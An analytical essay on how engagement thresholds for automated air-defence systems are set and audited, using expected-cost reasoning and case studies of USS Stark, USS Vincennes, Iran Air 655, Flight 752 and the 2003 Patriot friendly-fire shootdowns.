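# Setting and auditing engagement thresholds for autonomous defensive systems

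## What an engagement threshold is and what it trades off

An engagement threshold is the set of conditions under which a defensive weapon system fires at an approaching object, or recommends that its crew fire. These conditions include the strength of the evidence and the time remaining. Armies and navies use such systems against aircraft, missiles, rockets, shells and drones. Some of these systems can run the whole sequence from detection to launch with a person only supervising. *Automation and Autonomy in Air Defence Systems Catalogue* (Watts and Bode, 2021) lists twenty-eight air defence systems, which at least sixty states have operated.

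Such a system can make two kinds of error. A false engagement is firing at something that is not a threat, and it is called fratricide if the victim belongs to the defender's own side or an ally. A missed threat is a real attack that the system or its crew does not engage in time. With a given set of sensors, a stricter threshold makes false engagements rarer and missed threats more common. Better sensors can reduce both, but someone still has to choose the threshold.

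### One track from detection to firing

Suppose an object appears on the radar of a Patriot battery, a US Army unit that defends against aircraft and ballistic missiles. The computer joins successive radar returns into a track, which represents the object by its position, speed, heading and altitude. The U.S. Army's (2020) field manual on air and missile defence divides what follows into identifying the object, evaluating the threat, choosing a weapon, firing, and assessing the result.

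Identification means working out whether the track is friendly, neutral or hostile. Engagement criteria are the measurable features used to decide this. They are fairly easy to write for a ballistic missile because its flight path is distinctive, and the Army advises commanders to base the rules on the trajectory. They are harder to write for aircraft, partly because friend and enemy may fly the same type. Under the Army's criteria, an aircraft may count as hostile if it begins to attack, appears to be in an attack posture, or does not give the right friendly code.

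The missing code is weaker evidence of an enemy than a correct code is of a friend. In identification friend or foe (IFF), a radio sends a coded challenge and a friendly aircraft's transponder replies. A correct reply is good evidence of a friend. An aircraft that doesn't reply may be an enemy, but it may also be a friend with a broken transponder or the wrong code, or a neutral aircraft without military equipment. *Who Goes There* (1993), a study of friendly fire by the Office of Technology Assessment for the US Congress, likewise notes that the method sorts targets into friends and unknowns, and that most shooters would hesitate to fire on silence alone. DOT&E, the Pentagon's office for operational testing, describes the newer encrypted Mode 5 as one component of identification on Patriot, on Aegis warships and on aircraft. Encryption makes a friendly reply harder to fake but does little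 to show why an aircraft hasn't replied.

Threat evaluation adds estimates of the track's target, impact point and time of arrival. At this stage, the battery may still lack permission to fire on a hostile track heading for something worth defending.

That permission depends on the weapons control status, a standing order for a particular area and period. Under *weapons free*, crews may fire at any track they have not positively identified as friendly. Under *weapons tight*, the normal status, they may fire only at tracks that meet the rules for a hostile identification. Under *weapons hold*, they may fire only in self-defence or on a higher order. A change in status can therefore change whether crews may fire at an unknown track, even if the evidence about it stays the same. These are the joint definitions as the Army quoted them in 2020; a new edition of the joint publication appeared in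 April 2023, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Summary of Key Changes for AFDP 3-01, Counterair Operations*.

Rules of engagement are orders that state when military forces may use force and against whom. The Army treats weapons control status as one category of these rules, alongside identification criteria and the right of self-defence. No weapons control status removes that right. The U.S. Air Force notes that self-defence may or may not include defending others, and commanders normally specify which applies in special instructions.

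The last element is the operating mode. The U.S. Army's *Operations and Training Patriot* (1987) describes two. In automatic mode, the system selects and engages targets while the operators watch and can override it. In semi-automatic mode, the operators select and engage targets that the system has detected and processed. Identification has a separate setting, automatic or manual, so a crew can order every launch by hand and still be acting on an identity that the computer assigned. Because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without enough checking, the crew may order a launch without judging for themselves what the track is.

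Commanders can still intervene. An *engage hold* order blocks automatic fire at one track while the system stays in automatic mode. *Cease fire* stops the firing sequence but lets missiles in flight continue. *Hold fire* requires the crew to stop those missiles as well, if the equipment allows it.

### Who controls each layer

The conditions on that one track come from people who may never meet.

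| Who | What they settle |
|---|---|
| Designers | Which features the sensors measure, how the software turns them into an identity, which modes a crew can choose |
| Approving authority | In a theatre of war, the joint force commander approves the rules of engagement and the area air defence plan |
| Air defence commanders | Identification procedures, weapons control status, and the level of command that may authorise fire |
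| Crew | The mode, within the unit's standing procedures; manual identification; the order to fire, or the override |

The area air defence plan contains much of the detail. Under the U.S. Army's 2022 manual for short-range units, planners use that plan and the airspace control plan to find the identification criteria, the instructions for applying the rules of engagement and the criteria for self-defence.

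Army officers command the battery, but an area air defence commander, typically the head of the joint air component, controls all defensive fire in the airspace its missiles fly through. How many people a launch decision passes through depends on what the U.S. Army calls the mode of control. Under centralised control, a higher headquarters must authorise each engagement, while under decentralised control it monitors engagements and intervenes only by exception. The Army calls a unit "autonomous" when it has lost all contact with higher headquarters, regardless of how automated its weapons are, and the unit's commander then takes full responsibility for fire.

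Authority to engage tends to sit lower in the chain of command when time is short and higher when targets are hard to identify. Avenger units, which fire short-range missiles, and guns that shoot down rockets and mortar rounds generally receive this authority in advance, because their targets leave no time to request it from a higher level. The U.S. Air Force's *Counterair Operations* says that when the means of identification are poor, the lowest level with authority to engage may be a control and reporting centre, a radar and control unit that directs fighters and missile batteries across a whole sector.

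Automatic mode also moves the human decision earlier. *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (2021), a paper from the Washington think tank CNAS, says that a person activates such a weapon and the weapon then selects its target. Anyone checking afterwards whether the system kept to its threshold therefore needs the software version, the mode, the status in force at that minute and the criteria in the plan, as well as a record of the shot.

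### The cost of each error

How strong should the evidence be? Let *p* be the probability that the track is hostile, *F* the cost of a false engagement and *M* the cost of a missed threat. Firing is a mistake with probability 1 − *p*, so its expected cost is (1 − *p*)*F*. Holding fire is a mistake with probability *p*, at an expected cost of *pM*. Firing is the cheaper choice when (1 − *p*)*F* < *pM*, which rearranges to

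*p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*).

If a missed threat and a false engagement are equally bad, the threshold is 0.5. If a missed threat is nine times as bad, the threshold falls to 0.1.

The probability *p* depends on both the sensor's report and how common hostile tracks are. Suppose a sensor flags 95% of hostile tracks and 2% of harmless ones, and in quiet periods 1 track in 200 is hostile. Out of 20,000 tracks, the sensor flags 95 of the 100 hostile ones and 398 of the 19,900 harmless ones, so a flagged track is hostile with probability 95/493, or about 0.19. During a raid in which 1 track in 4 is hostile, that probability rises to about 0.94.

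| Share of tracks that are hostile | Chance that a flagged track is hostile | Fire if *M* = *F*? (threshold 0.5) | Fire if *M* = 9*F*? (threshold 0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 200 | 0.19 | No | Yes |
| 1 in 4 | 0.94 | Yes | Yes |

With *M* = 9*F*, the system fires in quiet skies, and about four in five of those engagements are mistaken even though nothing has malfunctioned. Over the 20,000 tracks, firing at every flagged one produces 398 false engagements and 5 missed threats, for a total loss of 443*F*. Never firing produces 100 missed threats, for a loss of 900*F*. If the two errors were equally bad, the totals would be 403*F* for firing and 100*F* for never firing. The two policies break even when a missed threat is about 4.2 times as bad as a false engagement.

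The rule may also explain why commanders change the weapons control status. If 1 track in 4 is hostile and *M* = 9*F*, a track about which the crew knows nothing else has a 0.25 probability of being hostile, which is above the threshold of 0.1. It then makes sense to fire at anything not identified as friendly, which is weapons free. If only 1 track in 200 is hostile, the probability is far below the threshold and the crew needs positive evidence of hostility before firing, which is weapons tight. A failure to answer IFF may not be enough. Suppose that one in twenty harmless aircraft fails to answer and that hostile aircraft never answer. Silence then multiplies the odds of hostility by twenty, which raises the probability from 1 in 200 to about 1 in 11, just below 0.1.

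This calculation requires numbers for *F* and *M*. In *Patriot Missile Supervisory Control Study*, a student case study at MIT, Bertuccelli (2004) estimated that a failure to launch could kill thousands of people and that a mistaken shot at a friendly aircraft would kill fewer than ten. If *M* is 100 times *F*, the threshold is about 0.01, which justifies firing at even a very doubtful track. But the estimate assumes an unusually deadly warhead and a small aircrew. If the aircraft is an airliner with 200 people aboard and the incoming missile would kill 20, the threshold is 0.91. Bertuccelli also doubted that this kind of theory fully describes Patriot crews, who did not seem to adjust their threshold or lose trust in the system when false targets appeared on their screens. He thought a better model would have to include time and pressure.

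The Office of Technology Assessment sketched the trade-off as a curve of total casualties. As measures against fratricide grow stricter, losses to friendly fire fall and losses to the enemy rise, so total losses are lowest at an intermediate level of strictness. The curve has no measured values behind it, but it is a fair argument against aiming for zero fratricide. The threshold alone is likely to have a limited effect on fratricide, because the same study reports that the Army attributed 45% of 58 direct-fire incidents from the Second World War, Korea and Vietnam to poor coordination and only 26% to misidentification.

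The simple rule leaves out a good deal: interceptors cost money, they sometimes miss, and another attack may follow. Let *c* be the cost of using an interceptor, including its value against later attacks, and *k* the chance that it hits its target, friendly or not. Firing now pays when *pkM* exceeds *c* + (1 − *p*)*kF*, or

*p* > (*F* + *c*/*k*) / (*F* + *M*).

If *M* = 9*F*, using an interceptor is half as bad as a false engagement, and the interceptor hits half the time, the threshold doubles from 0.1 to 0.2. The flagged track in the quiet sky, at 0.19, is now below the threshold. This version still considers each track separately and assumes that the sensor's error rates are known, which is a large assumption for rare attacks.

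### What waiting buys and costs

Evidence about a track usually improves as it comes closer, because its heading settles and a second sensor may confirm the first. But waiting uses up the decision window, which is the time between having enough evidence to judge the track and the last moment when firing can still stop it.

For Patriot against a ballistic missile, Bertuccelli allowed 20 seconds to detect the launch, 10 to 60 seconds for the crew to verify and identify it, and 20 seconds to pick a launcher and load the data, for a total of 50 to 100 seconds. The Iraqi missiles in his study flew for three to four minutes (Al Samoud) or six to seven (Al Hussein), so a crew had some time to think.

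Close-in weapons leave a supervisor almost no time to intervene. Watts and Bode give a response time of five to six seconds for Goalkeeper, a Dutch naval gun with a range of about two kilometres. A missile travelling at 300 metres a second covers that distance in under seven seconds. They describe the operator of Crotale, a French short-range missile system, as holding a time-limited veto, but the passage they quote is about overriding the computer's choice of sensor, not the decision to fire. Their figures come from open sources, including manufacturers' marketing, and are best treated as approximate. Still, at these speeds a supervisor can stop a mistaken engagement only if they suspect a problem before it starts.

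Delay also changes how a crew can shoot. With enough time, it can fire one interceptor, look at the result and fire again if the target survives. With less time, it can fire a salvo of two almost together. Suppose each interceptor has a 70% chance of hitting, independently of the other. Both methods stop 91% of threats, but the first uses 1.3 interceptors on average and the salvo always uses two. A crew that waits too long to fire, look and fire again must either use a salvo or fire once and accept a 70% chance of stopping the threat. Whether the wait was worthwhile depends on what the crew learned during it.

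### Pressures on the setting

A crew at a console is unlikely to do this arithmetic, and fear of loss, saturation and blame for inaction all push it towards firing early. On fear, Bertuccelli pointed to warnings of nuclear, biological or chemical attack, though by his count no Patriot crew had died in combat. On saturation, according to CNAS, designers gave air defence systems an automatic mode to cope with raids too large for human operators. Commanders also pass authority downwards as an air battle intensifies, in some cases to the leader of a single Avenger team. Both responses remove a check when the number of tracks is greatest. Finally, the U.S. Army holds the commander of a cut-off unit responsible for its "actions or inactions", so the commander can be blamed for holding fire.

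Firing early is harder to justify when the shooter is not in imminent danger. The Office of Technology Assessment found that in many fratricides of the 1991 Gulf War, the shooter fired quickly despite facing no imminent danger. It suggested more conservative rules for forces that can see and shoot farther than their enemy, but acknowledged that a slower campaign might have failed to encircle the Iraqi army.

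Other pressures favour delay. A mistake is likely to do more harm when civil or friendly traffic is present, and CNAS notes that Patriot and Aegis can return quickly to human control, which matters most when friendly aircraft share the airspace. Interceptors are scarce, so the Army bases its firing doctrine on the ratio of available interceptors to attackers. A wrong shot can start or widen a conflict, and the Army lists geopolitical sensitivities among the factors that determine how closely commanders control fire. Blame for errors is another pressure, since shooting at friendly forces damages morale and can make commanders overly cautious.

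Crews tend to hold fire in peacetime but favor firing in the first minutes of a raid. Part of that shift is justified, because hostile tracks are more common in a raid. The danger is that a crew may wrongly believe it is under attack. If it assumes that 1 track in 4 is hostile when the true rate is 1 in 200, it will put the probability that a flagged track is hostile at 94% instead of 19%.

An opponent can also exploit the threshold. It can send aircraft or drones towards the defended area to learn what speed, heading or distance provokes a response, then keep a real attack just outside those limits for as long as possible. Or it can send decoys that meet the criteria. Shooting a decoy harms nobody, so *F* is close to zero and the cost rule favours firing at almost everything until the magazine is empty. The Army therefore treats discrimination, the separation of real targets from decoys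 and other objects, as a separate task within identification. Its units also keep radars silent until late in an engagement and switch them on at different times and places. They do this mainly to make the radars harder to attack, but it also partly hides how the defence reacts.

The same concern gives militaries a reason to keep the values secret. Watts and Bode caution that they could not be sure which rules of engagement crews follow when using the systems in their catalogue. Outsiders can learn from published manuals who sets a threshold and what form it takes, but seldom its value.

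## The missed attack on USS Stark and the airliner shot down by USS Vincennes

The US Navy made both kinds of error in the Persian Gulf within fourteen months. On 17 May 1987 the frigate USS Stark failed to engage an Iraqi fighter, which hit it with two missiles and killed 37 of its crew. On 3 July 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner and killed all 290 people aboard. Iran and Iraq were at war and attacking merchant ships, and from 1987 American warships escorted tankers through the Gulf. Between the two incidents, American captains received firmer guidance that they did not have to be shot at before they could fire. The evidence is mixed on whether the attack on Stark led to the error on Vincennes.

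### An hour's warning on Stark

Rear Admiral Grant Sharp investigated the attack on Stark, and the U.S. Navy (2018) released a heavily redacted version of his report. The readable parts show that the crew had plenty of warning. In February 1987 a briefer told them that a deliberate attack on an American warship was unlikely, but that an indiscriminate one was a significant danger. A message in the days before the attack repeated the warning about indiscriminate attack. The captain, Glenn Brindel, attended a briefing on recent Iraqi attack missions on 16 May, and Iraqi aircraft flew two more attack missions the next morning.

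According to the U.S. Naval Institute's *Stark Report*, an American radar aircraft first warned the ship of an approaching Mirage fighter at 20:00 local time, over an hour before the missiles struck. At about 20:15 Brindel told the tactical action officer, who was running the combat centre, to watch the fighter closely.

Stark's own radar picked up the fighter at 21:01. Two minutes later, when it was 43 nautical miles away, an operator asked to send the standard radio warning. The tactical action officer, who assumed the aircraft would fly harmlessly past, told him to wait. At 21:05 the fighter turned towards the ship from 32.5 miles away, inside the nominal 38-mile range of its Exocet missiles, and nobody noticed at first. The pilot fired at 21:07 and again at 21:08. The tactical action officer saw the turn at about the time of the first launch and had a colleague call the captain's cabin,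 but nobody answered. The first missile hit at 21:09 and the second less than half a minute later.

Stark's last defence was Phalanx, a radar-directed gun that can fire at incoming missiles without a human order. It was in stand-by throughout, not automatic or semi-automatic mode. The immediate reason it did not fire is that nobody switched it to a mode in which it could. Its operator had gone to the toilet at 20:50 and had not come back. A badly connected wire made the gun fail one test intermittently, but Brindel's combat systems officer had told him that it would work in a mode called Battle Short. Stark also had anti-aircraft missiles and a 76 mm gun, but no officer ordered the crew to use them. Brindel and his watch disagreed about which condition of readiness the ship was in.

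The Iraqi pilot may also have made a false engagement. The Los Angeles Times (1987), citing the Pentagon's account, reported that he felt sure his target was inside a zone that Iran had closed to foreign ships. Iraq treated any ship in that zone as hostile, but American tracking data put Stark 10 to 15 miles outside it.

### What the rules said before and after

The orders in force already allowed Brindel to fire first. In the version the U.S. Navy released, they gave him the right and the responsibility to protect his ship, including against "the imminent threat of attack". They also included the sentence "We do not want, nor intend, to absorb a first attack." A captain was to ask an unidentified aircraft for its identity and intentions, repeat the request, warn it, and then do something to attract its attention. Stark's crew began this sequence only after the first missile was in the air,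 and used the wrong wording.

Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wrote in his endorsement of the U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) that the revised rules clarified commanders' authority "to take positive protective measures when hostile intent was manifested". Commanders also learned that they did not have to be shot at before responding, and that protecting their units was an "unambiguous responsibility".

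The new rules are mostly deleted from the public copy, so it is hard to say how far the formal threshold moved. One surviving sentence makes defence against attack, or the threat of imminent attack, the captain's primary responsibility. Captains had the right to fire first under both the old and the new rules, and the visible change is in emphasis.

A stricter reading of the old rules also probably did not cause the loss. Sharp concluded, as quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Navy Panel Stresses Safety After Stark Attack*, that the ship's weapons "if properly employed" could have defended it without its taking the first hit. The crew never judged the track, so clearer authority to fire would have helped only if someone had first recognised the danger.

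A second change came in September 1987, when the United States reissued a notice to airmen that asked aircraft in the region to listen on the distress frequencies and be ready to identify themselves. The notice warned that aircraft that did not answer, or that flew in a threatening manner, might be at risk. This made radio silence a recognised warning sign, although it has innocent explanations, as does silence on IFF.

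Captains could also see what had happened to the Stark's officers. Sharp recommended a court-martial for Brindel, according to unnamed officials cited in the Los Angeles Times article *Stark Skipper May Be Court-Martialed*. In the end, the Navy let Brindel and his tactical action officer resign.

### Seven minutes on Vincennes

Vincennes carried Aegis, a combat system that links a powerful radar to computers, displays and missiles. Its captain, Will Rogers, was already fighting Iranian gunboats when the airliner appeared. At 06:43 GMT, Vincennes and another warship had opened fire on the gunboats, some of which had shot at Vincennes's helicopter. According to ADST, an American archive of diplomatic history, Vincennes was in Iranian territorial waters during its pursuit of the gunboats, although its crew said in radio warnings that it was in international waters.

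Iran Air flight 655 took off for Dubai at 06:47, 27 minutes late, from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iran's air force also used. Aegis detected it at 47 miles, and an operator labelled it "unknown, assumed enemy". The identification supervisor checked an airline timetable in the combat centre but found no flight that matched the late departure.

At about 06:50 the same supervisor announced that the aircraft was an F-14 fighter. The U.S. Department of Defense traced this to his IFF equipment. Both civil and military aircraft reply in Mode III, but a Mode II reply suggests a military aircraft. He had selected the track as it left the airport, but the area from which his console accepted replies did not follow the aircraft automatically and stayed over Bandar Abbas for almost 90 seconds. Unusual air conditions were carrying signals farther than normal, so the console could have picked up a Mode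 II reply from a military aircraft on the ground. The Mode II code matched one that intelligence reports associated with Iranian F-14s. Aegis recorded only Mode III replies from the airliner, but another operator added the F-14 label to the large display.

Rogers's air-warfare officer then told the regional naval commander, Rear Admiral Anthony Less, that the ship would fire at 20 miles unless the aircraft turned away. Less agreed, provided the ship warned it first. Less had no live data link to check the identification. One officer in the combat centre stood up and said the track might be a commercial aircraft, and Rogers raised a hand to acknowledge him. When the aircraft reached 20 miles, at 06:52, Rogers held fire because he had detected no radar emissions to confirm it was a fighter.

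In the next two minutes, the crew's picture of the aircraft moved away from the recorded data.

| Distance from ship | Altitude recorded by Aegis | What crew members reported or later recalled |
|---|---|---|
| 20 miles | 10,000 feet, climbing | One operator: descent had begun between 25 and 20 miles |
| 15 miles | 11,000 feet, climbing | One operator: 11,000 feet; another: 7,700 feet |
| 10 miles, at launch | 12,950 feet, climbing | 7,800 feet; 10,000 feet and falling; 6,000 to 7,000 feet |
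| 8 miles, at impact | 13,500 feet | About 7,000 feet |

Some of these memories probably formed afterwards. The inquiry found that 7,800 feet was the airliner's altitude 33 seconds after the missiles hit, as it fell. But at least one petty officer did start calling out a falling altitude 20 to 30 seconds before Rogers decided to fire, while his own console would have shown it rising. The investigators thought that stress had led him to fit the data to the attack he expected. He may instead have misread the display, or others may have mistaken a distance he read out for the altitude.

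Rogers's main air-warfare adviser passed the report on without checking the readout in front of him. "I had no reason to doubt them", he said of the men who had made it. The large screens Rogers was watching could not show live altitude. Automation bias alone does not explain the error, because the crew accepted a misleading IFF reading from a machine but then trusted a colleague's spoken report over a correct readout.

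The crew also reported a speed of about 445 knots, but Aegis recorded about 380. A reused track number might explain the difference. The airliner's track number changed from 4474 to 4131, and by 06:52 the old number belonged to an aircraft 110 miles away flying at 448 knots. An operator called up that track for five seconds. The inquiry ruled out a duplicate number for 4131 on the data link, and nothing shows that the operator's look at the other track misled anyone else, so the similar speeds may be a coincidence.

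Rogers decided to fire and gave the order at about 06:54. An operator pressed the button authorising the launch and Rogers turned the firing key, so Aegis was not firing in automatic mode. The ship's one working Phalanx gun was in automatic mode, but with a hold-fire setting on. Rogers had known of the possible threat for less than four minutes, and General George Crist, the head of US Central Command, estimated that Rogers actually had less than one minute to decide.

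The inquiry counted nine warnings that the airliner could have received, five on a military distress frequency and four on the civil one. Some of the military calls addressed an Iranian fighter or F-14. The civil calls addressed an "unknown" or "unidentified" aircraft, and the investigators conceded that a pilot might not know which aircraft was being called. The pilot was probably too busy with take-off to monitor the distress frequency. A separate inquiry by the International Civil Aviation Organization, a UN agency, found that the calls went out on the wrong frequency and to an Iranian aircraft that did not exist, according to the Iran Chamber Society's *Shooting Down Iran Air Flight 655*. That second-hand summary fits the military calls but not the civil ones.

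The recordings also showed that the Pentagon's first account was wrong. Crowe had told the public that the aircraft was diving, at 7,000 to 9,000 feet, and outside its air corridor, as the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* noted. The ship's tapes showed it climbing inside the corridor, and without them the crew's version might well have been accepted.

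### What a written rule would have done

An Aegis crew can also give the computer instructions in advance through doctrine statements, which are if-then rules for identifying or engaging tracks automatically. The section on combat systems doctrine is blank in the public copy of the Vincennes inquiry, so the following example and its numbers are invented.

| Part of the rule | Invented example: "Low, fast missile" |
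|---|---|
| If all of these are true | The track is below 500 feet, faster than 500 knots, within 15 miles, due to pass within 1 mile of the ship, and has not given a friendly IFF reply |
| Then | Engage it with two missiles |
| In semi-automatic mode | The computer recommends the engagement and waits for an operator's order |
| In automatic mode | The computer starts the engagement unless an operator stops it |

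On the invented ship, the rule would work as follows:

1. The air-warfare officer drafts the statement and the captain approves it.
2. An operator enters it into the computer, where it has no effect yet.
3. The operator activates it on the captain's order, in one of the two modes.
4. The computer tests every track against it as new radar data arrive. If one condition fails, nothing happens.
5. If all the conditions hold, the computer recommends or starts the engagement, depending on the mode.
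6. The captain can have the statement switched off when the danger passes or friendly aircraft arrive.

The division of authority here is partly a guess, but it resembles the arrangement for Vincennes's written standing and battle orders, which Rogers signed himself. The investigators asked their analysts which doctrine had been "enabled and entered", which suggests that a doctrine statement could be stored in the computer without being active. An audit would therefore need to establish when a rule was activated as well as its text.

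Flight 655 would not have triggered this rule. When Vincennes fired, the airliner was at 12,950 feet and 385 knots, so it failed two conditions. Exocets fly low and fast, so the ones that hit Stark would probably have met the rule if the radar had detected them in time.

Suppose instead that the rule covered attacking aircraft, and tested whether a track was labeled F-14, was closing on the ship and had come within 10 miles. Flight 655 met all three conditions because a person had mislabeled it. In automatic mode, the ship would have fired without an order from Rogers.

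CNAS blames the shootdown on overloaded commanders and suggests that better automated processing of the data might have prevented it. Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the Navy's inquiry, similarly thought that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on the data in Aegis. That is plausible for the aircraft's altitude and speed, but for its identity it depends on whether the software would have accepted the crew's label.

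### Did the first loss cause the second error?

In the U.S. Department of Defense report, Fogarty drew a direct link by listing "The Stark incident" among sixteen main grounds for Rogers's decision. The public text of Rogers's own list of indicators doesn't mention Stark, but one entry is deleted. There is better evidence for an indirect link through the revised rules and the briefings. Crowe wrote that arriving crews heard about past experience in the Gulf and that their duty to defend themselves "in a forehanded manner" was stressed to them.

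Under the cost rule, the attack on Stark could have lowered the threshold by making a missed threat seem worse. Rogers's superiors disagreed, and whether a lower threshold explains the shootdown depends on who was right. Crowe believed that Rogers would probably have acted the same way without the F-14 label, because the aircraft would still have been "unidentified assumed hostile". If Crowe was right, the threshold was decisive. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Admits Error in Downing Iranian Jet, Clears Captain, Crew*, he said at a press conference that Rogers "never received the clear evidence that he thought he needed" to show that the aircraft was not joining the fight. That puts the burden of proof on the unknown aircraft, much as *weapons free* does.

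Crist thought the last report of a descent might have been pivotal. If so, the main fault was in the evidence, and a captain under the older rules might also have fired on what he believed was an F-14 diving at his ship. Crist's view seems to fit Rogers's behaviour better, since Rogers had held fire at 20 miles although the aircraft had already been labelled an F-14. But the aircraft was also getting closer and time was running out, so it is hard to separate the effect of the report from the effect of the growing urgency.

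The captain of the frigate USS Sides, which was about 18 miles from Vincennes and under the same regional command, judged the same aircraft not to be a threat. He considered its path relative to his ship, the F-14's limited ability to attack ships, the lack of radar emissions, and precedent. An operator on Sides identified the aircraft as a civil flight. The memory of Stark alone therefore did not make every captain fire. The comparison is imperfect, because the airliner was not flying straight at Sides and Sides was not fighting gunboats.

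More recent events also gave reason for fear. Iranian fighters had taken off during a battle with American ships on 18 April 1988, and one had kept approaching a US cruiser despite warnings until the cruiser damaged it with a missile. Iran had since moved F-14s to Bandar Abbas, and intelligence reports warned of an attack around the Fourth of July.

Experience could also mislead crews about how much of the traffic around them was civilian. In the month before the shootdown, ships in the Gulf issued 150 challenges, 125 of them to Iranian military aircraft and only two to airliners. But these figures covered only the aircraft that crews had chosen to challenge. More than 1,700 commercial flights a week passed through a single control centre in the region, and ten were due to leave Bandar Abbas that day.

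Conditions aboard the ship made checking harder. One of its two main guns had jammed, and a sharp turn at 30 knots threw books and loose equipment around the combat centre. The officer at one key air-warfare post had not completed his qualification. Rogers had moved much of the coordination to another officer, who had to handle radio reports on both the air and surface fights. Because the ship had deployed at short notice, it had missed two of the usual exercises for the Gulf.

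The attack on Stark probably made Rogers readier to fire, but the false reports and the gunfight seem to have mattered more. Officials largely treated the case that way. Fogarty recommended no change to the rules of engagement, but he asked the Navy to consider showing altitude on the large displays and making the IFF equipment follow a selected track. Defense Secretary Frank Carlucci promised display changes and psychological testing of operators, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors*.

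Nobody was punished for the Vincennes shootdown. Crist had issued a letter of censure to the air-warfare adviser, but Carlucci had it withdrawn on Crowe's advice. Brindel's career, however, had ended after the attack on the Stark, and the contrast may have taught captains that failing to fire was the more dangerous mistake to their careers. That lesson would be slightly unfair, since Brindel failed more through inattention than through restraint.

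### Flight 752

In January 2020 an Iranian air defence crew made a similar error, although it had not recently missed an attack. Iran had fired ballistic missiles at bases in Iraq that housed American troops, and its air defenders expected retaliation, but civil flights from Tehran continued. On 8 January a Revolutionary Guards missile unit shot down Ukraine International Airlines flight 752 shortly after take-off, killing all 176 people aboard.

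Iran's civil aviation authority reported that the crew had failed to realign the launcher after moving it, so the airliner appeared to come from the wrong direction. It said the operator could not reach his command centre and fired without permission, so on this account a person again made the decision. Canadian investigators considered the Iranian explanation incomplete and also blamed senior officials for leaving the airspace open.

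Bode and Watts (2021), in *Meaning-less Human Control*, count flights 655 and 752 among the failures that show how little real control operators of air defence systems may have. They argue that automation has left people with a small but impossibly complex role. Both crews decided quickly, which supports this argument, but neither was merely approving a machine's choice.

Both crews expected an attack, had little time, and were watching airspace that airliners still used. Keeping airliners away from the defenders would have reduced the danger without changing either threshold. Fogarty proposed something similar in 1988, when he recommended that airliners climb to at least 25,000 feet over land before crossing the Gulf.

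## Patriot fire on friendly aircraft in Iraq, 2003

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, US Army Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado on the night of 22 March and a US Navy F/A-18 Hornet on 2 April, killing all three people aboard the two aircraft. On 24 March, a US Air Force F-16 fired on a Patriot radar that had locked on to it.

The batteries were deployed to stop ballistic missiles. Patriot had no assigned role against aircraft, according to the Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the US defence secretary. But crews could fire in self-defence at anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radar signals. Both fatal shots began with a track that the system had classified as a missile.

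### How an aircraft came to look like a missile

Patriot's computer classifies each track as, for example, an aircraft, ballistic missile or anti-radiation missile. This classification largely determines whether the track is identified as hostile, because crews assume that a missile flying at them is hostile. According to the UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), the public summary of the Royal Air Force's Board of Inquiry, Patriot recognised hostile missiles by their flight profile and other characteristics, including the lack of an IFF reply.

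An anti-radiation missile descends fast towards the radar it is homing on, and a jet landing at an airfield near the battery descends in much the same way. The stored criteria were also very broad because they had to cover many different missiles in use around the world. As an invented example, if one missile glides in at 250 metres a second and another dives at 900, a single speed range that covers both also covers a jet descending at 260.

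The jet's flight profile fitted a missile, and so did its failure to answer IFF interrogation, because missiles carry no transponder. The Board of Inquiry concluded that a correct encrypted reply would have prevented both the classification and the engagement, so the jet's safety depended on a single working transponder.

### The Tornado

The Tornado was the second of a pair returning to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait. It had just begun its descent and was at 17,938 feet when the missile hit. McCarthy (2013), in *A System Theoretic Safety Analysis of Friendly Fire Prevention*, a master's thesis at MIT, describes the approach as a combat landing, in which the pilot stays high until late and then dives towards the runway. The Patriot crew, watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles, saw a track marked with the symbol for an anti-radiation missile and heading straight at them. They challenged the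 track by IFF, got no answer and launched.

Ground crew had tested the Tornado's encrypted IFF, known as Mode 4, before engine start. The Board found no firm evidence that it responded to any challenge during the mission, and thought the most likely explanation was a power failure that gave no warning in the cockpit. The battery's Mode 4 equipment was working, but nobody had loaded its codes for Mode 1, an unencrypted mode that all coalition aircraft used. The Board counted this as a contributory factor, though if the Tornado's IFF had lost all power, it would presumably not have responded on Mode 1 either.

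The battery also lacked its communications equipment, which was still on its way from the United States, so it reached battalion headquarters through a radio relay with a neighbouring battery. The Board called this "autonomous" operation, in the Army's sense of a unit cut off from headquarters. The crew had no wider air picture that might have identified a returning British jet. McCarthy doubted that the voice relay could have made up for this, because asking about one track would probably have taken too long during an apparent attack.

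Accounts differ on whether the crew or the system fired. The Ministry of Defence describes a crew that decided to launch. US Central Command also found that the crew fired, in "perceived self-defense", within the rules and without negligence, according to American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). Neither account gives the operating mode. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory who led its review of the shootdowns, implies in *Patriot Wars* (2017) that it was automatic. He writes that commanders put launchers on standby after the Tornado's loss so that the system could remain in automatic mode without firing. If the battery was in automatic mode on 22 March, the crew may have done no more than let the launch go ahead.

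Accounts also differ on how long the crew had to decide. The Board put it at about one minute, while *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) put it at less than ten seconds. The two figures may cover different intervals, perhaps the whole approach and the final prompt respectively. The difference matters because the Board believed that a short delay would probably have saved the aircraft, whose changing flight path would have led the computer to reclassify it. The crew could have waited for that if they had a minute, but with ten seconds they could do little more than accept or reject what the screen showed.

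### The F-16

In the 24 March incident, a pilot decided to fire on a Patriot battery. Its radar had locked on to his F-16 about 30 miles south of Najaf, and his anti-radiation missile damaged the radar but hurt nobody, according to Fox News' *F-16 Fires on Patriot Missile Battery*. The Defense Science Board says the battery was mistaken for an enemy one. The Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a ‘Friendly Fire’ Failing* reported that the battery had locked on in preparation for launching a missile.

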